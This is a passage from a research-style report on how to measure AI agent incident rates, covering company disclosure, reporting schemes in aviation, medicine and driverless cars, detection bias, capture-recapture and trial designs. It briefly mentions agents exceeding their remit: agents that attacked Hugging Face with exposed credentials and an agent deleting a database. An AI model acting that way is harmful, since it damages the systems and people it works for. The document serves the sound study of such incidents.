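Companies also have legitimate reasons not to publish incident rates. One is that a comparison between companies could mislead customers. Consider two invented companies that use agents equally often but differ in how well they detect incidents:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Actual incidents | 20 | 40 |
| Share detected | 80% | 25% |
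| Published incidents | 16 | 10 |
| Published rate per 1,000 sessions | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Actual rate per 1,000 sessions | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Customers who trusted the published rates would choose Company B, even though its actual rate is twice Company A's. The easiest way for Company A to improve its published rate would be to monitor less. Differences in incident severity, attribution rules and the kind of work agents do would distort the comparison further. Publishing detection methods and definitions alongside the rate would help, but few customers could correct for the differences.

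Publishing incident rates could also make internal records less reliable. If a manager's bonus or a large contract depends on the number of agent incidents, staff have a reason to call an incident a user error or a near miss. The company might then lose the information it needs to prevent the next incident. This is speculative for agents, but the disagreements over Replit and Amazon show how easily people can reclassify an event without lying about the facts.

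The security argument for withholding incident data is strongest soon after an incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined login credentials exposed on the internet with flaws in the company's systems. If Hugging Face had published both before fixing them, other attackers could have used them too. But a company can keep such details private and still publish how many incidents it had. Knowing that a company had 12 agent incidents in 160,000 sessions would help an attacker very little.

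Early accounts may also be wrong or incomplete. OpenAI's first announcement in July gave preliminary findings, and the public did not learn about the May and June warnings until the August report. A company that has to publish within days may name the wrong cause and struggle to correct it later. The AI Act deals with this by letting providers send regulators an incomplete first report and a full one later, as Taylor Wessing explains.

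Most of these objections apply to public reports that give details or name the company. They are much weaker against confidential reports that an authority combines into anonymous totals, as California plans to do for the narrow set of incidents its law covers. Companies could still misclassify or miss incidents, but customers could not use the totals to compare companies, and attackers would learn little from them.

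## Incident reporting joined to records of use

A confidential reporting scheme could show how many incidents AI agents cause, but calculating the incident rate would also require records of how much organisations use them. Aviation, medicine and road transport have collected safety reports for much longer, and their reports give a rate only where somebody separately counts flights, treatments or miles.

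### What other industries count

| Scheme | Who reports | What protects them | What it counts | Exposure | Main known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, voluntarily | Confidentiality and limited immunity from penalties | Incidents and near misses | None | People choose whether to report |
| Official aviation accident statistics | Operators notify investigators, as the law requires | Investigators look for causes and do not assign blame | Accidents and serious incidents | Flight hours or departures | Agencies define flight hours differently |
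| MAUDE, the US medical-device database | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must; patients and doctors may | A report is not an admission that the device caused harm | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | None that is reliable | Many events go unreported |
| US crash reports for automated vehicles | Companies must | Some confidentiality for business information | Crashes above a set threshold | Miles, where companies disclose them | Cars that transmit crash data reveal more crashes |

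NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than 2 million reports since 1976. It now receives about 100,000 a year, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, a US pilots' association. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and can punish pilots, pays for the system but doesn't handle the confidential reports. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details before sharing the data. The FAA also gives pilots a reason to report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who breaks a rule by accident can often avoid a penalty by reporting it within 10 days, if the FAA has found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

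These incentives produce many reports, but the reports don't give an incident rate. A rise in reports could come from more near misses, more flights or more pilots who know about the immunity. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites a study in which accidents helped to predict later voluntary reports, so a crash may lead people to report events they would otherwise have ignored. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says its reports can't show the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend.

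NASA also ran a survey of airline pilots that came closer to measuring an incident rate. According to the National Academies, it recorded each anonymous pilot's flight hours and number of flights, and researchers could link these to the pilot's other answers. Each pilot could therefore report both incidents and amount of flying for the same period. IBM's survey of technology executives had a count of incidents but no measured count of agents' actions. A company could copy NASA's approach by asking engineers each month how many agent sessions they ran and how many caused an incident, though the answers would still depend on memory.

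Aviation accident statistics avoid the problem because operators log flights whether or not anything goes wrong. Even so, the accident counts and the flight hours needed to calculate a rate come from different sources. Kolomiiets merged records from 128 sources into a collection of 279,485 aviation occurrences, but it has no flight hours, which other agencies gather under their own definitions. The accident records also have gaps. Only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 led to a published final report.

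MAUDE has no reliable count of how often devices are used. An infusion pump with ten times as many reported malfunctions as another may still have a lower malfunction rate if hospitals use it a hundred times as often. The US Food and Drug Administration, which runs the database, warns against calculating rates from it for this reason and because many events go unreported.

### Automated vehicles

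Automated vehicles are the closest comparison to AI agents, because people can compare news-based and mandatory records of the same events. California requires companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on the press, for the period from January 2019 to February 2025.

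The news-based database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. More importantly, the database gave almost no indication of when collisions rose or fell. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Allowing for a delay of up to six months raised it to at most 0.20, so slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch.

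Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of recorded incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. But if there had been no real trend, chance would have produced a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. Even when the mileage is known, a few dozen incidents may be too few to show whether the rate is changing.

The federal road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes since 2021, but it doesn't collect the matching mileage, so its totals can't be used to rank companies by safety. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, divides its crashes by the miles its cars drove without a human driver, and publishes comparisons of that rate with the crash rates of people driving in the same areas.

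That comparison is difficult because minor human errors often go unrecorded. Waymo's sensors can record a slight scrape that two human drivers would settle without calling the police. The human rate for minor crashes is therefore too low unless researchers adjust it, and comparisons of crashes that cause injuries are more reliable. Similarly, a company that logs every wrong refund an agent issues, but not those its staff issue, would make the agent look worse than the people it replaced.

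### The smallest useful record

For agents, a useful record has to count use even in months when nothing goes wrong, and sort incidents and use into the same categories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that makes these choices explicit: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. A company might ask, "Among agent sessions that can change production, how many disrupt service for customers per year?"

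Answering such questions takes only a few fields:

| What to record | Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Use, every month | Sessions and actions, by type of task | Refunds and code changes carry different risks |
| | The same counts, by permission level | An agent that can only read data has fewer ways to do harm |
| Each incident or near miss | Type of task and permission level | The incident can be matched to the right amount of use |
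| | Severity, with near misses separate | A caught mistake should not count as an outage |
| | When the fault arose, and when and how someone detected it | Changes in monitoring can otherwise look like changes in risk |
| | The attribution rule and the decision | Others can recount under a broader or narrower rule |

With five types of task and four permission levels, the monthly record of use would have only 20 rows, which software could fill in automatically. It would contain no customer names or details of security flaws.

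Permission levels matter most. The invented company from the worked example had 6 incidents in 40,000 sessions in year one and 12 in 160,000 in year two, so its rate per session halved. Suppose its records also showed what the agents were allowed to do:

| Permission | Year one: incidents / sessions | Per 1,000 | Year two: incidents / sessions | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read data only | 1 / 35,000 | 0.03 | 3 / 154,000 | 0.02 |
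| Change production | 5 / 5,000 | 1.0 | 9 / 6,000 | 1.5 |
| All sessions | 6 / 40,000 | 0.15 | 12 / 160,000 | 0.075 |

The overall incident rate fell because most of the new sessions were low-risk, while the rate for agents that could change production rose by half. There were so few incidents that this rise could be due to chance, but it would not have been visible from the overall rate alone.

Nobody can add this information later from public reports. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the level of tool access for any of their 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources had no information on how the safeguards had performed.

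Existing proposals describe incidents in much more detail than they describe use. Trout and colleagues suggest that the fields in an incident database should include the system, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the root cause and any logs of tool calls. Their list has no field for how much the organisation used the agent, although they recommend elsewhere that insurers work with model providers to track usage.

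The OECD proposed a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. A shared format would help because existing catalogues are hard to combine. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that two public catalogues, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, record different fields. But reports filed after incidents don't cover the sessions in which nothing happened.

### When better detection looks like more harm

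Even with a complete record of use, better monitoring can make a safer year look worse. If agents cause 100 incidents one year and 90 the next, but staff detect 40% of them the first year and 80% the second, the company records 40 incidents and then 72.

Trout and colleagues see signs of this in OpenAI's figures. Between 2024 and 2025, the company's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. If OpenAI had also become 20% better at finding violations, the underlying rate of violations would have fallen by about 27%. These figures aren't an incident rate, because they mix harm that occurred with harm that OpenAI prevented.

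Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers, since a constant bias cancels out when analysts compare two periods. This holds only if detection stays the same, so a company that installs a new monitoring tool in its second year can't reliably compare that year with the first.

Recording how each incident was detected partly solves this problem. If a new monitor detected 5 of the invented company's 12 incidents in year two, the company could compare the other 7 with the 6 from year one. But this could make year two look too safe, because the monitor may have caught some problems that customers would otherwise have reported later.

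A company could also measure its detection rate directly by planting harmless faults and counting how many its staff or software notice. If they notice 30 of 50, or 60%, then 12 recorded incidents suggest about 20 in total. With only 50 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%, which gives a range of 17 to 26 incidents before allowing for chance variation in the number of incidents. The estimate would also be too low if the planted faults were easier to spot than real ones, for example if the planted faults were obviously wrong refunds and the real ones were slightly wrong tax codes.

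### Who could hold the record

No single organisation has everything the record needs. The deployer sees the incidents, while the provider often has the best count of use.

A regulator could require companies to report incidents, but existing AI laws cover few ordinary deployers, and companies may not want to report near misses to an authority that can fine them. Trout and colleagues suggest a voluntary, anonymous database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on NASA's system, combined with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. They doubt that a voluntary scheme alone would persuade developers to share near misses that could damage their reputation.

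Providers could publish much more than they do, but even a few percentages make estimates possible. In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures for the share of its weekly users who showed signs of suicidal planning and for how often its models responded badly in difficult test conversations. They combined these with estimates of US chatbot use to calculate that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with about 2.4 million and 4 million harmful responses. The share of conversations that went wrong therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, while the number rose by two-thirds. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

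These estimates are rough because they assume that people use other companies' chatbots as they use ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's test results reflect ordinary conversations. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, they estimated only a 59% chance that use was rising while the harm rate was not. The study is also limited to chatbot answers, which providers can observe more easily than the later consequences of an agent's work.

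Insurers see some of those later consequences, because a customer has to document a loss to claim for it. They could also require customers to report how much they use agents, as some car insurers do with miles driven. Insurers could then pool this data, as large insurers did when they formed CyberAcuView in 2021 to analyse their combined data on cyber incidents. In medicine, the Closed Claims Project pooled malpractice claims against anaesthetists. The claims didn't give an incident rate, but Trout and colleagues credit the resulting best practices with helping to reduce deaths sharply.

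But claims leave out near misses and losses too small to claim for. Some disputes take years, and many losses caused by agents currently fall under general cyber or liability policies, where insurers might not label them as AI incidents. Insurers also have reasons to keep data to themselves. Trout and colleagues, many of whom work in insurance, acknowledge that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. The group expects less secrecy with agents, because the technology changes so fast that old data soon loses its commercial value.

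Auditors could check a sample of a company's sessions against its incident log. This would increase confidence in that company's incident count, but companies that agree to an audit may have fewer problems than those that refuse.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, a more permanent form of outside scrutiny. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could compare a developer's incident log with its telemetry, if their access covers both. They would be well placed to count incidents involving agents that the developer runs itself, but not those in customers' systems.

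An independent industry body without the power to punish is probably the most promising holder of records of both incidents and use. Providers or deployers could send it monthly counts of use, deployers could report incidents, and auditors could check a sample of both. No such scheme for AI agents appears to be working yet, and one would have to limit the burden on companies. Reviewers of the proposals by Trout and colleagues warned that agents work in so many industries that a form detailed enough to be useful everywhere could take too long to complete.

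### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Researchers sometimes use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both, a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists developed it to count animals. For example, they mark and release some fish, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one list has 300 agent incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear on both. The second list contains 60 of the 300 incidents on the first, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, its 200 entries imply a total of 1,000:

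Estimated total = 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000

The two lists contain 440 different incidents between them, so about 560 of the estimated 1,000 are missing from both. Because the size of the overlap depends partly on chance, the total could range from roughly 810 to 1,170.

This calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of appearing on the other. Public AI catalogues violate that assumption because they draw on the same press reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases miss unreported events and over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

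Imagine 2,000 incidents, of which newspapers cover 400. One catalogue finds 300 of those 400 and another finds 200, with neither influencing the other. They would share about 150 incidents, and the formula would give:

Estimated total = 300 × 200 ÷ 150 = 400

The answer is correct for the 400 incidents in the press but misses the other 1,600. Adding more catalogues based on the same newspapers would only make the estimate of those 400 more precise. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues warn that the 115 duplicates they merged can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found. Kolomiiets rejected the method for aviation because the collection already included the two worldwide lists that might have served as an independent check.

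Errors in matching entries can make the estimate too high or too low. If analysts fail to recognise that two entries describe the same event, they undercount the overlap and the formula overestimates the total. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries in the OECD's monitor that fit their question about self-harm in 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general reports.

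More complex versions of the method can account for some of these problems. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) groups incidents that different sources tend to report in similar ways. It estimates that existing records include 53% to 72% of fatal incidents but 62% to 81% of deaths, which suggests that larger incidents are more likely to be recorded. Even this model may not remove all dependence between the sources.

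The method might work better inside a company, where the lists can come from different kinds of detection, such as automatic alerts and customer complaints. These are not fully independent either. A total checkout failure would trigger both, which would make the estimate too low unless the company analysed severe and minor incidents separately. An early alert might also let engineers fix a fault before any customer notices, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Insurance claims could provide a third list. If different pairs of lists then produced very different estimates, that would show that at least some of the lists were not independent.

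## Comparative studies that could measure the effect of agents on incidents

An incident rate measures how often things go wrong, but not how many of the incidents would have happened without agents. If agents cause 1 incident per 1,000 changes and engineers doing the same work would have caused 2, using agents has reduced incidents. To make this comparison, researchers could introduce agents to teams in random order, trace past incidents back to the changes that caused them, or follow several organisations for years using the same definitions.

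### Giving teams agents in random order

Companies often introduce a new tool a few teams at a time. If they draw the order by lot, the teams still waiting form a fair comparison group. Suppose the invented online shop divides its teams into three groups at random:

| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No agents | Agents | Agents | Agents |
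| Group B | No agents | No agents | Agents | Agents |
| Group C | No agents | No agents | No agents | Agents |

With this schedule, the shop could measure the effect of the first year of use but not the second. Group A's second year starts in month 19, when Group C gets agents and no group without agents is left for comparison. To measure the effect of the second year, the shop would have to keep Group C waiting until month 30. If every team already had agents, the shop could use the same schedule to test a higher level of autonomy, such as letting agents release changes without approval.

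The shop would need each team's incidents, number of changes and scheduled start date. It should define an incident before the draw, and analyse teams by their scheduled date even if some start late, because the teams that delay may have more fragile systems. It should also assign each incident to the month in which the team merged the faulty change, and follow every change for the same period after the merge, say three months.

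The count should include all of a team's incidents, whoever caused them, because agents can affect work they don't do. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* describes an Alibaba trial in which workers who supervised an agent switched away less often from the chats they still handled themselves. In software development, agents could instead make other people's work worse by overloading reviewers.

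Incidents per team per month is the safest main measure, because agents also affect the number of changes. Many trivial, harmless changes could lower the rate per change even if customers had as many outages as before. The shop could report both rates.

### How many changes a trial needs

Incidents are rare, so a trial needs a very large number of changes. If r1 and r2 are the incident rates without and with agents, the approximate number in each group is:

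Changes per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r1 + r2) ÷ (r2 − r1)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

| Incidents per 1,000 changes | Changes per group | Expected incidents in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| From 1 to 1.25 | 282,000 | 282 and 353 |
| From 2 to 4 | 11,800 | 24 and 47 |
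| From 2 to 2.5 | 141,000 | 282 and 353 |

A study needs twelve times as much data to detect a 25% rise in incidents as to detect a doubling, although a 25% rise could still matter a great deal to a bank.

The base rates in the table are realistic for severe incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,981 of 855,282 changes in one part of Meta caused a severe incident between January 2022 and May 2023, or 2.3 per 1,000. In a later sample, 305 of 181,052 changes did, or 1.7 per 1,000. A company that also counts milder incidents would need fewer changes. If it had 10 incidents per 1,000 changes, it could detect a 25% rise with about 28,000 changes per group, but agents may not affect the rate of milder incidents in the same way as the rate of severe ones.

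The company with the doubling target, which He and colleagues studied, produced 196,212 pull requests in 28 months. Splitting them into two equal groups would give about 98,000 each, enough to detect a rise from 1 incident per 1,000 pull requests to about 1.44. Detecting a rise to 1.25 would take nearly three times as many pull requests.

This calculation assumes that changes are independent, and they aren't. A team with a fragile payment system will have more incidents than one that maintains a help page, whichever tools they use. Statisticians multiply the number of changes by a design effect to allow for this:

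Design effect = 1 + (changes per team − 1) × within-team correlation

With 200 changes per team and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.01, or 2.99. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 per 1,000 would then take about 70,000 changes per group, from roughly 350 teams.

Running the trial for longer would help much less than adding teams. If the 802 developers in He and colleagues' study had worked in 100 teams, each team would have made about 1,960 changes and the design effect would be nearly 21. The company couldn't reliably detect even a doubling of the incident rate. To do that at this correlation, a trial needs at least 235 teams per group, however many changes each team makes.

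A correlation of 0.01 may be too pessimistic, because for events this rare it means that incident rates vary between teams with a standard deviation of about 4 per 1,000, more than twice the average rate. At a correlation of 0.001, the same 100 teams would be enough to detect a doubling of the incident rate. A company can estimate its own correlation from its old incident log before it commits to a trial. A staggered rollout also allows the company to compare each team with its own past, which removes some of the effect of lasting differences between teams.

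An agent's effect on incidents is harder to measure when it does only part of the work. At Alibaba, fewer than 10% of chats were suitable for the agent. If an agent doubled the incident rate in a tenth of the chats, the overall rate would rise only from 1 to 1.1 per 1,000, and a trial would need about 1.6 million chats per group to detect that. Alibaba identified the suitable chats in both groups, which allows a comparison of those chats alone. Each group would then need about 23,500 suitable chats, drawn from about 235,000 chats of all kinds, but the comparison would miss any effect on the rest of the work.

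### What companies already randomise

The main drawback of a staggered rollout is delay. A company that expects AI to raise its output by half won't want a third of its engineers to wait eighteen months. People may also use an agent on a private account while they wait, or refuse to take part, as many did in METR's second trial.

Companies run shorter trials on their own engineers. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes how Meta tested a tool that drafts fixes when a reviewer criticises a change. In two safety trials, Meta compared engineers who had the tool with a control group who didn't, to check that the tool did not slow reviews down. It then released improved models to everyone at once, so that nobody had to stay in a control group with an older model.

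*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes another rollout at Meta, which in spring 2026 began letting some engineers check their own changes with AI help and release them without a colleague reviewing them first. Meta tracked defects and reverts among those changes, but teams opted in, and those that volunteer for less review may have better tests or simpler code. If Meta had chosen at random the order in which teams joined, the same records could have shown whether dropping the review caused more defects.

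Microsoft also did not use random assignment when it introduced command-line coding agents in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares merged pull requests, not incidents, between engineers who used the agents in the week of 5 January and engineers who never did.

### Tracing incidents back to changes

In a case-control study, researchers take changes that caused an incident (the cases) and a sample of changes that did not (the controls), then compare how often agents wrote the changes in each group. The study can use incidents that have already happened, so researchers don't have to wait for a tool to be introduced.

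The hardest part of such a study is linking each incident to the change that caused it, which some large companies already do. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) examined outages at Meta, where about 2 in 1,000 changes cause one. For each outage, a main expert, usually the author of the change, marked the lines that had caused it, and three other engineers checked the answer. The researchers kept only cases in which the main expert was highly confident. They wanted to help reviewers find risky lines, so they did not record whether an agent or a person had written them.

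Amazon has similar records. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) started with 377 Prime Video postmortems that listed a code change as the cause. A language model linked the postmortems to the code changes, and experts verified all the links from 2024. The final dataset has 149 changes that caused incidents and 2,831 that did not. The design is close to a case-control study, but the researchers were predicting risk and did not compare agents with people.

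Suppose the invented company collects 200 changes that caused incidents and 800 that did not:

| | Agent-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused an incident | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Did not | 480 | 320 | 800 |

Agents wrote 60% of the controls. If their changes were no riskier than people's, they should also have written about 60% of the cases, but they wrote 70%. The odds ratio expresses the difference:

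Odds ratio = (140 ÷ 60) ÷ (480 ÷ 320) ≈ 1.56

Because incidents are rare, this is close to the ratio between the two incident rates, so an agent's change was about 56% more likely to cause an incident than a person's. The 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.11 to 2.17. If the company also knows that 2 in 1,000 of all its changes cause an incident, it can work out that the rates are about 2.3 per 1,000 for agents and 1.5 per 1,000 for people.

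Researchers would have to examine only 1,000 changes, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands in a rollout. But at 2 incidents per 1,000 changes, it would still take about 100,000 changes to produce the 200 cases, so only a large company or a group of smaller ones could do this quickly. Adding more controls would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 cases. Even an unlimited number of controls would narrow the interval only to about 1.15 to 2.10.

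### Missing labels and different tasks

The result also depends on knowing who wrote each change. Suppose a quarter of agent-written changes carry no label, so that they look human:

| How the company records authorship | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly for every change | 1.56 | 1.11 to 2.17 |
| A quarter of agents' changes unlabelled among cases and controls | 1.35 | 0.99 to 1.84 |
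| The same, but investigators discover the agent's role after an incident | 2.85 | 2.04 to 3.98 |

Missing authorship labels can hide the effect, and investigating incidents more thoroughly than ordinary changes can nearly double the estimate. Liu and colleagues' main expert would usually know whether an agent had written the change. In a case-control study, someone else should therefore determine authorship, using the same method for all 1,000 changes and without knowing which ones caused incidents.

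The main threat to a comparison between agents and people is that they do different work. Suppose agents cause 1.5 incidents per 1,000 routine changes and 9 per 1,000 difficult ones, while people cause 1 and 6, so that agents are 50% riskier at both kinds of work. If 90% of agents' changes are routine but only 40% of people's are, agents will average 2.25 incidents per 1,000 changes and people 4, which would make agents look much safer.

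Existing comparisons may not separate the effect of using agents from differences in the work that agents and people do. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found changes that could break other software in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's. Agents may be more careful, or people may do more of the kinds of work that are likely to break something.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) traces bugs backwards in public projects. When a person fixed a bug, the previous change to the same file came from Claude Code about a third as often as its share of all changes would predict. For OpenHands and Aider, the ratios were 0.38 and 0.56. But the previous change to a file is often not the one that introduced the bug, and agents may work mostly on files that people rarely need to fix. Having experts trace each bug to its source would identify the right change, but it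 would not correct for differences between the tasks that agents and people do.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing controls from the same repository, month and type of task as each case. If agents cause more incidents because they write larger changes, also matching on size would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

Even a well-matched study would miss harm that agents do to other people's work. If agents keep reviewers so busy that they overlook faults in everyone's changes, the incident rates for agents' and colleagues' changes could both double without affecting the odds ratio. A staggered rollout would be much more likely to detect this. The matched study would also miss incidents that don't involve a code change, such as a deleted database, unless it also sampled agents' commands.

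The method could work outside software if the records exist. A retailer could compare 200 wrong refunds with 800 correct ones from the same weeks and check whether an agent or a member of staff issued each. As in software, the study would mainly require time from experts who can establish what went wrong.

### Following several organisations

A trial or case-control study at one company can't show whether the result applies elsewhere. A panel study would follow the same organisations for two years or more, using monthly counts of incidents and agent use taken from the minimum record described earlier.

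A panel of companies needs common definitions of a change and an incident. According to Kurup and colleagues, about 5% of production changes at Prime Video lead to an incident with a formal postmortem, which is 25 times the figure that Liu and colleagues give for Meta. The companies probably count changes and incidents differently, since differences in how careful their engineers are seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the panel pooled these figures without common definitions, the combined rate would depend mostly on how much data each company contributed.

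The members would have to agree on definitions, attribution rules and the main analysis before anyone saw results. Otherwise, a company could argue afterwards that its worst outage was a user error. Independent staff would check a sample of incidents at each organisation and classify them by the same rules. The analysis would compare each organisation with its own past, using the different dates on which members gave agents more freedom.

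The main threat to this comparison is that companies do not choose those dates at random. A company may restore human approval after an unusually bad quarter. The next quarter would probably be better anyway, so some of the improvement credited to approval would only be a return to normal. Companies may also loosen controls because they have just improved their tests. Panel members could choose the dates of planned changes by lot, which would make part of the study a randomised trial.

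Organisations may also leave when their results get worse. Suppose 40 members of equal size each start with 1 incident per 1,000 changes, and the rate rises to 3 at ten of them. The average across all 40 is then 1.5. If eight of those ten leave, the average among the remaining 32 is about 1.13, and most of the rise disappears from the data. Members should therefore agree at the start to supply basic counts for the full period, even if they stop taking part in everything else.

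A panel would be the slowest of the designs and probably the most expensive, because it would need paid independent staff for years and wouldn't produce its main result until the second year or later. Data on millions of changes also wouldn't make up for having few members. In a panel of 20 organisations, one that replaced its monitoring system could noticeably shift the result. But a panel could cover customer support, finance and other work that the engineering studies reveal little about.

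### When few human-only changes remain

Comparing agents with people is becoming harder because fewer people work without agents. At the company with the doubling target, about 90% of pull requests had the AI label by April 2026.

If people wrote only 10% of changes, the main obstacle to a comparison would be that those changes were unusual. They might be one-line settings, emergency repairs or work on an old system that agents handle badly. Statistical adjustment can't recover how people would have done on ordinary work if they no longer do any. He et al. also warn that safer changes may be more likely to get the label. The smaller number of human-only changes is a lesser problem. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 incidents per 1,000 would take about 96,000 changes in total, roughly twice as many as with an even split.

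Companies that still have many teams without agents could run a trial now, comparing teams with and without them. Others will have to compare levels of autonomy, permission or review. They could test whether agents cause more incidents when they can change production directly, or when nobody reads their code before release. The results wouldn't show whether agents are safer than people, but they would help these companies decide what agents may do and how much to review their work. Managers are also more likely to agree to add a safeguard for randomly chosen teams than to give randomly chosen agents access to a live database.

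*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically approves code changes if they pass eligibility rules, a risk score, a review by a language model and automated checks. The system had reviewed 535,290 changes, which had one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes and one-third the revert rate. Random assignment would still matter because the system selects for low-risk changes, which could explain some of the difference.

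The system selects the changes that look least likely to cause trouble for automatic review, and these would probably have had few incidents with any reviewer. The result therefore doesn't show that automatic review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the changes were not assigned at random. They add that it is hard to tell which change caused an incident when several go live close together, and that people also use AI in changes that count as human-written.

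Meta could make a fairer comparison by sending a random half of the changes that qualify for automatic approval to human reviewers. If other changes cause 2 incidents per 1,000, the qualifying ones cause about 0.04 per 1,000. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 588,000 changes per group. At the system's peak of 25,000 reviews a day, with about 60% approved, Meta could collect them in roughly eleven weeks. But its engineers would have to review 588,000 changes, and the company automated those reviews to save their time. Sending a smaller share to people would reduce the daily workload but lengthen the trial.

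### Model updates during a study

A two-year study would span many versions of an agent. Three major models came out within six months at the company with the doubling target, and He and colleagues could not separate the models' effects from the growth in use. As a check, they tested an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model had appeared. The invented release seemed to raise output as much as the real ones did.

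Researchers can account for agent updates during a study by recording which version produced each change and introducing major updates in random order too. If half the teams get a new model six weeks before the others, researchers can compare the two versions in the same weeks. Six weeks may be too short to detect a difference in severe incidents at one company, so several companies would need to combine their results. This approach is better than freezing one version for two years, because the results would then describe an agent that hardly anyone still used, and the provider might retire the model before the study ended.

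### Who may publish

Most of the data for such studies would belong to companies with an interest in the results. Adams and colleagues give the incident rate only as a fraction of another rate that they don't disclose, and they withhold exact dates and data on individual changes. Kurup and colleagues can't release Prime Video's data. In another study, He and colleagues could not share their company's data either, but they published their statistical code.

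A study of incidents would need stronger terms, because the company could lose customers over a bad result. The contract should let the researchers publish whatever they find, except that the company could remove customer details and descriptions of unfixed security flaws within a fixed time. The researchers should also register the study publicly before it starts. If twenty companies ran trials and only the ten with reassuring results published them, the combined evidence would be misleading even if every trial were sound.

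He et al. call for staggered rollouts and studies across several firms to separate the effect of accumulated use from that of better models. Kurup et al. plan to run their risk tool silently during live events, then test it in a randomised comparison. That comparison would measure the effect of the tool, not of agents, but it would combine random assignment with incidents that experts have traced to individual changes. If Prime Video also recorded which changes agents wrote, it would have most of what a trial of agents needs.
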